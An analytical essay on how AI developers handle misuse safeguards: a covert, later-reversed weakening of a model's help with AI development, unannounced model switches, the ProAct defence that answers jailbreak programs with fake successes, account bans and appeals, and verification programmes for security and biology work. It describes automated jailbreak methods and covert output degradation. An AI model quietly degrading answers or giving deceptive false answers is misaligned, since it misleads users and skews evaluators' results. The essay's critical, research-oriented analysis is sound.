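Users can see all of Anthropic's responses described so far, but one of Fable 5's original safeguards was hidden. When the model launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic could weaken the help by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a light form of retraining. Fable 5 would still appear to help, and Anthropic would not notify the user.

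Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect people who ignored the terms.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, suggests why Anthropic might have kept the restriction hidden. Automated jailbreak methods often try many prompts and use each result to improve the next prompt. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published one that relied on whether a classifier flagged each attempt. A visible notice gives an attacker that signal, while an answer slightly worse than usual is much harder to score.

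The essay nevertheless opposes the hidden restriction. Users can't report a false positive that they can't see, so the developer loses a source of corrections and some of its incentive to make them. The restriction could also expand without outsiders noticing. Several safety researchers could not tell whether it covered their work and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The essay also asks why Anthropic did not use silence against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous, if silence works so well.

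*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a mixture of objections from other critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected mainly to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for research it was preventing others from doing.

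Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The restriction remained, and by September it was one of the categories in which Anthropic charged for refusals. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change on his blog but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

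A comment under the essay shows how hard a hidden change can be to notice. After the reversal, the commenter was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when they saw a notice that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8. The quality was high enough that they would not have known without the notice. This is only one person's experience, and the switch was to another good model, not a deliberate weakening. But a safety researcher might do the same kind of work, finding an error in published research.

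### An unannounced switch in Codex

OpenAI had a similar problem a few months earlier. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread from February, a Codex user posted a log in which GPT-5.2 answered although the user had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. The user checked only after the tool became slower and felt different. The log does not show why the model changed.

In another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted OpenAI's plan to notify people whenever cybersecurity checks sent them to another model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by late April, Codex displayed such a notice and let users report mistakes. An unannounced switch may therefore happen because a company introduced a safeguard before building the notice, not because it wanted to keep the switch secret. The effect on the user's work is the same in either case.

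### Answering attackers with false successes

Some researchers propose giving attackers false answers. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that attackers learn from ordinary refusals what to change. They tested PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until a model complies, against a filter that refused suspicious requests. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% had succeeded by the first step, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth.

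The final figure is 100% by definition, because the team counted only successful attacks. The figures show that most of these attacks needed several attempts, but not how much the refusals helped the attackers. An attacker who tried five different wordings without reading the replies would also have more successes by the fifth attempt than by the first. Measuring the refusals' effect would require a comparison with that kind of attacker.

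In the team's defence, ProAct, one language model detects when the protected model has refused for safety reasons. A second model then writes a harmless reply that looks like the forbidden answer, such as a meaningless string of symbols presented as encoded instructions. A third model checks whether the reply looks convincing and triggers another version if it doesn't. The attacking program counts the reply as a success and stops.

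Zhao and colleagues tested four attack programs on six models with four sets of harmful requests, a total of 96 combinations. With the ProAct defence, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in half of the combinations, although some attacks had rarely worked without it. In the best case, the success rate fell from 94% to zero. ProAct was weaker against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation. In one test on Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 95% to 74%.

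ProAct worked better with a filter that checks the model's answers. On GPT-4.1-mini, the X-Teaming attack succeeded 8% to 26% of the time against the filter alone and at most 2% of the time with ProAct added. The false success ended the attack, so the filter had to catch it only once.

These results apply to programs that stop at the first apparent success. The team ran the attacks with their original settings, so the programs were not designed to handle false answers. A person would probably try to decode the symbols and find that they meant nothing, and a revised program could keep searching.

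The team also reports that ProAct does not make models less useful. But it measured usefulness with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and word count. A model has little reason to refuse those requests, so ProAct would rarely activate during the test. ProAct does activate when a model wrongly refuses an honest user. A toxicologist could then receive a string of symbols that supposedly contains the dose information they need. A more fluent false answer could endanger a patient.

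ProAct could also ruin a researcher's results. Two automated judges rated 100 of its false answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model fully complied with the harmful request. The average scores were 4.80 and 4.52. An independent researcher who used such a judge would conclude that the model nearly always gave harmful help, when it had given none.

### How much to hide

Hidden weakening distorts research in the opposite direction, by making a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can complete 80% of the tasks in a test of AI-development skills, but a hidden safeguard affects 40% of the tasks and lowers success on those to 50%. The measured score is then

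0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

If a weaker model answers without notice, an outside evaluator would unknowingly underestimate the original model's ability. A visible fallback lets the evaluator report the affected tasks separately. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, already lets researchers choose which model answers after a Fable 5 refusal. If every model refuses, Inspect records that a content filter stopped the response.

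False answers would also reach many people who aren't attackers. In the imaginary service with 10 million accounts, only 22% of the accounts still under suspicion after review belonged to attackers, while 47% belonged to researchers and security workers. A defence like ProAct acts on every safety refusal, without waiting for this review.

Developers can limit what attackers learn without deceiving anyone. They can monitor an account without announcing it, since that doesn't change the answers, and they can openly decline to say which words or which stage of the safeguards caused a block. Delays and usage limits slow attackers down, and charges make each attempt more expensive, without making the results false.

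Naming the general subject of a block probably helps honest users more than attackers. Anthropic's guide lists five policy areas, so if all five were equally likely, naming one would give the sender log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information. But someone who has just asked about a virus can already guess that the biology classifier was responsible, and so learns very little from the label. The label is much more useful to a programmer whose harmless file triggered the same classifier.

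The case for hiding a restriction is strongest when attackers can automate their search for jailbreaks and one success could do enormous harm. Even then, a developer would need good evidence that secrecy slows attackers substantially, because the damage a hidden restriction does to honest work is hard to measure.

### Holding back a model

A developer that does not trust its safeguards can also delay a release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to help safety and security measures keep pace with development.

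A pause doesn't require judging individual users, so it can't produce a false positive in the usual sense. But everyone who would have used the new model has to wait, including security engineers who could have used it to find and fix flaws. Independent researchers also have to wait to test its safeguards, unless the company gives them early access.

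## Reviewing flagged accounts and correcting mistakes

Even a careful developer will suspend or ban some honest users, so it needs a way to find those mistakes and undo them. Usually the user has to appeal first. Whether the appeal can succeed depends on what the reviewer sees, what the developer has told the user, what evidence the user can send, who decides and how long the decision takes.

### What the reviewer sees

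A reviewer can rarely clear an account from the refused requests alone. In the earlier example, the attacker and the toxicologist both asked the same question about doses three times. The reviewer also needs to see the rest of those conversations, a random sample of the account's ordinary requests and the rule that triggered the flag. For specialised subjects, the reviewer needs help from a colleague who knows the field, because a general moderator may not be able to tell a forensic chemist's question from a poisoner's.

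The developer should hide the detector's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. A reviewer who knows the system rated an account 99% suspicious may simply agree, and the review then adds little evidence.

OpenAI describes a similar review in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about users who may be planning violence. Trained staff look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance, which is just as true of questions about software flaws or viruses. But the post covers only violence, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI reviews a security engineer's account.

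### What the developer tells the user

A useful notice states the rule, the subject and approximate date of the conduct, whether a person made the decision, and how to appeal. With that information, the toxicologist can find the conversation about doses and explain it.

OpenAI's notices have sometimes contained much less. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user quotes one that refers only to activity "not permitted under our policies". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons.

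Warnings can be just as vague. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, software developer sergeykomlev describes building a tool to export account records from the developer's own product and receiving a cyber abuse warning about a day later. The developer appealed with a full explanation, but OpenAI's reply didn't identify the prompt that triggered the warning, the policy section or the behaviour to avoid. An OpenAI representative later called the suggestion to provide clearer information "useful feedback" but gave no date for doing so.

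Naming the subject in a ban notice reveals as little to a prober as naming it when a single request is blocked, and adding the date reveals hardly any more. Developers still have some reason to be vague, because quoting the decisive request would show a prober exactly what triggered the ban.

Knowing which rule was applied matters particularly to safety researchers. OpenAI's help page on warnings and closures lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a ground for a warning, and someone who tests jailbreaks has done that. In an appeal, they have to explain why they did it, while a toxicologist has to explain the subject. Neither can write the right appeal without knowing which rule applied.

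### What the user can submit

OpenAI asks users who appeal for account identifiers, relevant information about the account's activity and their reasons for thinking the decision was wrong. These are sensible requests, but a banned user may no longer have the records needed to answer them. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), an article on a VPN review site, reports complaints from users banned in November 2026 that their notes and chat histories had disappeared with their accounts. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This helps an honest user check what they sent, but researchers should still keep their own logs.

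Documents that existed before the ban are much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because they are clearly harder for an attacker to fake. As an example with invented percentages, suppose 90% of honest users and 60% of attackers can write a plausible explanation. Receiving one then reduces the odds that the user is an attacker by only a third. If 50% of honest researchers but only 2% of attackers can produce a dated test plan that someone outside the project will confirm, receiving one divides the odds by 25.

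Users can't answer some accusations without more detail. The same VPN site's article describes a user who reported losing an account because OpenAI had linked it to one it banned earlier. The user denied having a second account, but OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. Honest colleagues may share a payment card, but they can explain that only if the developer tells them the card linked their accounts.

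### Who decides, and how fast

Someone who took no part in the original decision should decide the appeal and have the power to reverse it. Anthropic's Safeguards team both designs the detection systems and investigates appeals. OpenAI says in its post on violence that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but the purpose of an appeal is to find mistakes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to answer appeals by a deadline. An earlier OpenAI help page, from June 2026, said the company would respond "as promptly as possible", and the current one gives no timeframe. Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than normal. Delay can make an appeal pointless. For example, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day cybersecurity suspension ends, so a reply after the seven days wouldn't help them.

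Many users complain instead that their appeals are rejected too quickly. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one says OpenAI rejected an appeal over "Cyber Abuse" within 10 minutes. Another user, quoted by the VPN site, sent a detailed second appeal in November and says it was rejected in about a minute.

These reports don't show how OpenAI handles most appeals, because people who get their accounts back quickly have less reason to post. A reviewer could reject an obvious spammer's appeal in a minute, but that isn't enough time to read weeks of technical conversations.

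The outcomes are sometimes confused as well. The user in *Account Deactivated* (2026) says OpenAI first called the ban an error and promised to restore access. Two days after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding a "warning" and would consider no further appeals, while the account remained closed. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter, tanwe, had used ChatGPT to screen the résumés of security specialists, which mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI also refused to consider more appeals from the recruiter, but a staff member opened a conversation through a support ticket after the recruiter posted on the forum.

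A rule against repeated appeals saves time on spam, but users need a way to submit new evidence. Without one, people who can attract public attention have a better chance of getting a mistake corrected than those who can't.

A large company can afford to review appeals properly. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 99,500 hours, or about 110 full-time reviewers if each works 900 hours in six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans before they took effect would take about 3,200 people at the same rate. So it is reasonable to let software ban obvious bulk accounts, as long as a person reads the appeals.

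### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more than either company has publicly promised. A hosting service that suspends or closes an account because of content that is illegal or breaks its terms must give the user a statement of reasons, which has to cover the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated systems and the ways to challenge the decision. The December 2025 notice to the OpenAI user would fall well short of this.

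The Act places further duties on online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely on automation alone to decide those complaints. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding.

These rules may not cover a typical ban for boundary probing. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. The platform rules fit publicly shared conversations much better than private ones, where most probing happens. A developer could still apply the same standards to every ban, and the most useful one to copy would be the requirement that a person take part in deciding complaints.

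### The log4j case

A security researcher known online as log4j reverse engineered the software of a 2025 Samsung television. On October 23, 2026, log4j reported that OpenAI had banned their account for "cyber abuse". According to the fullest report, *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, log4j also lost about $500 of prepaid credit with the account.

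OpenAI restored the account on November 3, 11 days later. In an email that log4j posted as a screenshot, the company apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

That email is all that OpenAI is known to have confirmed about the account. The rest comes from log4j, who says the work took place locally on log4j's own device and didn't involve looking for vulnerabilities to abuse or writing exploits. The link between the ban and the television is an inference, though a plausible one. log4j had published the work two days before the ban, and *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that other people who reverse engineered devices or their own code with OpenAI's tools also received warnings or restrictions. But the email mentions neither reverse engineering nor a change of policy.

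Some press coverage blurred this distinction. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, says that OpenAI's apology said the company had never banned reverse engineering. Koebler traces that statement to a post by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. According to 新智元, he wrote this on October 26, eight days before the apology. The post is good evidence that OpenAI did not intend to ban reverse engineering, but it doesn't explain what happened to log4j's account.

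According to 新智元, the ban notice named the category of cyber abuse but not the request that led to the ban, so the researcher had to guess which part of the work to defend. The apology didn't identify the request either. A user in the June forum thread quotes a restoration email with the same words, "incorrectly deactivated", so OpenAI was probably using a template. Other researchers can't tell from that wording whether they can safely do the same work.

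The case involved a television rather than a test of a model's refusals, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats safety researchers. It is still useful because companies rarely admit that a particular ban was wrong.

Restoring access may also not undo all the damage. The user in the June thread had paid on June 7 and lost the account on June 25. OpenAI later restored the account but moved it to the free plan. A full correction would return the paid time and remove the mistaken flags from the account's record, since otherwise a few ordinary requests could trigger another ban. The developer should also look for other accounts that the same rule caught, including those whose owners never appealed.

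### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The table combines its figures from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
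|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The ratios are approximate because some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period.

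Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. More than one appeal in ten now succeeds, compared with about one in thirty before. Anthropic may have started banning more honest people, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. A single mistake that affected thousands of accounts could also have caused the increase.

The figures don't separate bans for boundary probing, such as a researcher testing jailbreaks, from bans for other violations. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from unsupported regions, and the total presumably includes fraudulent accounts, such as those in the distillation campaigns. The two reports from 2025 list only the Usage Policy as a ground for bans, so the later totals may cover more kinds of cases than the earlier ones.

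### Why overturned bans don't give the error rate

It is tempting to read the last column as an error rate and conclude that Anthropic got only 0.37% of its bans wrong in early 2026. But a wrongful ban appears in that column only if the user appeals and the reviewer then grants the appeal. The relationship is

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of valid appeals granted).

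Both shares on the right are unknown. Suppose 10% of wronged users appeal and reviewers grant half of the valid appeals. The estimate for the first half of 2026 is then

42,000 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 840,000,

or 7.4% of all bans. If instead 50% of wronged users appeal and reviewers grant 90% of the valid appeals, the estimate is

42,000 / (0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 93,000,

or 0.8%. These shares are assumptions, not measurements, and the published figures fit both pairs. The first implies that 84,000 of the 398,000 appeals were valid, and the second implies about 47,000.

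The lowest possible figure is 42,000, if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. All the estimates assume that every overturned ban was a mistake. If reviewers overturned one in five out of leniency or because an attacker persuaded them, the estimates all fall by a fifth.

A developer shouldn't aim for a low number of overturned bans. The number falls when the developer makes fewer mistakes, but it also falls when the appeal form is hard to find or when software rejects valid appeals. Fixing these problems would make the developer's published record look worse.

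### A blind audit of random bans

A developer can measure the error rate much more directly by reviewing a random sample of bans again, whether or not the users appealed. Reviewers should not know which accounts the developer banned, so the auditors can mix in accounts that remain open, including some with many flags, and remove every sign of the earlier decision. Two people should judge each account independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

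The sample can be fairly small. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the number of bans needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where p is the expected share of wrongful bans. If p is 5% and the margin is 1 percentage point, n is about 1,825. A sample of 2,000 leaves some room for records that reviewers can't assess.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 of the 2,000 bans to be wrongful. The estimated rate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval is

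5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 4.0% to 6.0%.

Across 11.4 million bans, that range would mean about 460,000 to 680,000 wrongful ones. If reviewers found only 16 mistakes, the rate would be 0.8%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, would run from about 0.5% to 1.3%, or 56,000 to 148,000 bans. The first result would rule out both estimates above, while the second would rule out only the higher one. At half an hour per review and two reviewers per ban, the audit would take about 2,000 hours, not counting time spent on the accounts mixed in.

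A sample of all bans would reveal almost nothing about how often researchers are banned by mistake. If 1% of bans result from cyber abuse or attempts to bypass safeguards, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 such bans. The developer should draw a separate sample from this group. If reviewers found 150 mistakes among 1,000 of these bans, the error rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12.8% to 17.2%. The developer would then know that this group needed attention, even if the overall error rate was low.

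The confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw, not the reviewers' own errors, which can matter more. Suppose reviewers correctly clear 90% of honest users but also clear 2% of real violators. If only 1% of bans are wrongful, reviewers will report

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.9%,

nearly three times the true rate. The auditors can estimate both error rates by adding accounts whose history they already know, such as those of hired red-teamers posing as attackers and of staff doing ordinary security work. They can then correct the result with

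true rate = (reported rate − share of violators cleared) / (share of honest users cleared − share of violators cleared).

With these error rates, a reported 5% becomes (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. The correction will be too optimistic if the known cases are easier than real ones, so the known cases should include accounts that reviewers disagree about, such as that of a researcher who rewords the same dangerous question a hundred times.

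## Verifying who users are and what their work is for

Every method so far relies on inferring what people want from how their accounts behave. A developer can instead ask them to prove who they are and what they do. In a trusted access programme, the developer checks this evidence and loosens some safeguards for the people it approves. The toxicologist could then prove once that they work at a hospital, instead of rewording every question about doses.

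### What a developer can check

An applicant makes several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID and a live selfie | What the person wants |
| Affiliation | Company email address, business registration or the employer's confirmation | Whether the employer knows about this project |
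| Authorisation for a target | Written permission from whoever controls the system | Whether the user will stay within it |
| Account security | A physical security key | Whether the account holder is honest |
| Purpose | A description of the work and a record of similar work | Whether the description is true and will stay true |

Wybitul argued that evidence about purpose has to come from outside the conversation. Such evidence can make a stated purpose more believable but can't prove it, because criminals can have genuine credentials too. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Two companies this person had broken into supposedly paid $2,000 and $5,000.

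The checks are still useful because they make lying harder and give the developer someone to hold responsible. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system for AI models used in biology, based on how banks verify customers at the start and then monitor their transactions. The proposal relies on the vetting that research institutions already do, because monitoring alone cannot show who is responsible for misuse. It adds screening of the model's outputs and of each user's behaviour over time, to detect people who pass the identity check and gradually turn to misuse.

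The imaginary service from earlier shows how much verification could help. After review, 3,219 accounts were still under suspicion, and 22% of them belonged to attackers. Suppose the service invites all of these users to verify themselves, and 5% of the attackers, 50% of the researchers and security workers, and 20% of everyone else succeed.

| Result | Attackers | Honest users | Share who are attackers |
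|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36 | 950 | 3.7% |
| Not verified | 684 | 1,549 | 31% |

Passing verification is good evidence that a user is honest. More than two thirds of the people who fail are also honest, so failing is weak evidence against them. The 36 attackers who pass are more dangerous than before because they now face looser safeguards, so a developer has to keep monitoring the people it approves.

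### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, for people doing authorised security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two tiers in August: Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more offensive work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses).

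Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device they use to sign in. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona first checks an organisation, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and suitable.

The security key is required because a verified account is worth stealing. In one case in Anthropic's threat report, an attacker stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A physical key makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it also gives honest users a new way to lose access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the required security setting turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message. Someone who loses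 every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

OpenAI approves Blue access only for a specific person or service, workspace or project, model, and product. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to customers.

Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. Red reduces refusals on those three models too and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Since Red is open only to organisations, an independent security researcher generally can't get looser safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models.

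Even approved users have some requests blocked. OpenAI says it may block, slow or reroute a request that looks risky, abusive or too ambiguous to complete safely, and the model may also refuse.

Daybreak can also distort research on refusals. Through OpenAI's Responses API, which lets other software use its models, a request to a model before GPT-6.1 Terra gets the sender's highest approved tier unless the sender chooses another setting. Terra and later models default to the standard safeguards. A verified researcher who runs the same test on an old and a new model without choosing a setting could therefore find more refusals on the new one only because the defaults differ.

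### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched its equivalent programme in April 2026, along with the model Claude Opus 4.7. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking the coding tool Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new configuration options. Claude Code blocked the request and displayed a link to the programme's application form. Another researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), reports being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

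The Cyber Verification Program at first had a single level of access. In an approval email of September 2, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work by default on the approved accounts. Applicants could not use the form to unlock work that Anthropic considered almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

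In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
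| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | None |

Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access has stricter evidence requirements. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

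Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible, since an attacker can easily fake either one.

At every tier, Anthropic still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps participants' data by default to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

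The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the toxicologist would gain nothing from joining it.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have had fewer options. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says only a set of US organisations could use it at first, and R&D World describes the biology programme as invitation-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists can now apply, but Anthropic has published much less about what they must prove than about what security workers must prove.

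In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. The organisation must confirm that it has controls against misuse by its own staff. It must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone uses the access in violation of the terms.

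The virologist in Taiwan from the first section, whose university had no institutional account, probably couldn't sign this form. Organisations that aren't yet OpenAI customers can use it, but the person who signs must have the authority to commit the whole university to these terms.

OpenAI also has a more selective scheme for institutions with service agreements. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation.

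### When verification fails

Users can pass the identity check and still fail to get access. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports that Persona accepted their documents, but OpenAI then said their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was "ineligible". The researcher was already a member of Anthropic's programme.

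OpenAI's representative replied that staff could not override the result or give more details, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The verification page nevertheless displayed an instruction to retry, which the researcher did four or five times without success. The researcher says OpenAI approved a coworker on the same team after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected the problem arose because they had first applied to the organisation programme by mistake.

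This is one person's report, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it didn't disclose. An identity check and an eligibility decision are also separate steps, so passing the first and failing the second isn't necessarily a bug. But the message combined the two, so the researcher couldn't tell whether to fix a document, change an account setting or give up.

OpenAI's help pages confirm that the representative was following company policy. In August, OpenAI ruled out retries and appeals. By November, it allowed another attempt if the verification page offered one, but still said its support staff could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

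OpenAI's own verification process has also had a technical problem. OpenAI corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised, but these users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't said how many people this affected or whether the error had let in people who didn't qualify.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to bring stronger evidence, which is more useful than a final rejection without reasons. A better process would also tell applicants which check they failed and have a person correct obvious mistakes. Telling someone that their ID was unreadable, for example, reveals nothing about how to get past a safety classifier.

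### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join both cybersecurity programmes, but only at the lowest tier. Anthropic reserves exploit development and penetration testing for organisations. A consultant who works alone could apply as a firm if, for example, the firm was recently credited with finding a published flaw. Without such proof, the firm needs at least two certified testers.

Access to verification can also depend on which product someone uses. In the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, someone told a user of the coding tool Cursor that the programme was available in Cursor to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

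Students often lack the track record for a convincing application. OpenAI's age limit excludes anyone under 18, including teenagers who enter security competitions. Anthropic lets universities apply for its cybersecurity programme, but students then depend on their university to do so. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists has the same problem, because a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, must sign up before the rest of the group can join.

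Location excludes other people regardless of their qualifications. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic doesn't serve some countries at all.

An individual can't join either cybersecurity programme without proving their identity, which is hardest on people who need anonymity. A researcher might fear punishment from a government for exposing flaws in its systems. An evaluator might want to test a model without the developer knowing, so that their account is treated like any other. An outside body could verify these people and confirm this to the developer without naming them. The developer would then have to trust that body, and would still need a way to stop a verified user who misused the access.

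### The scientists Anthropic banned

Knowing that a user is a scientist reveals little about what their work is for, as five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show. In each case, practicing scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

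In the first case, a classifier in May 2026 blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect its transmission and its ability to escape immunity. The application suggested that civilian researchers were involved, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

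In the second case, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In the third, a user had Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both researchers described largely therapeutic goals, although one also told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

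Anthropic was more certain about how these people got access than about what they wanted. It says they evaded its regional restrictions, and cites this as the reason for the bans in the two toxin cases. It could therefore enforce its rules without deciding whether anyone was working on a weapon. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude was making worse.

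Some coverage makes the findings sound more definite. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* includes the word "possible", but "blocked" poorly describes the last three cases, in which Claude mostly gave the help before Anthropic banned the accounts. According to the article itself, Anthropic withheld names partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims.

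Evading a regional block is also weak evidence of bad intent, because even a scientist studying crop diseases has to evade the block to use Claude in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. Hiding the subject of the research is somewhat stronger evidence, but scientists may also do this to protect unpublished results or follow their employer's secrecy rules.

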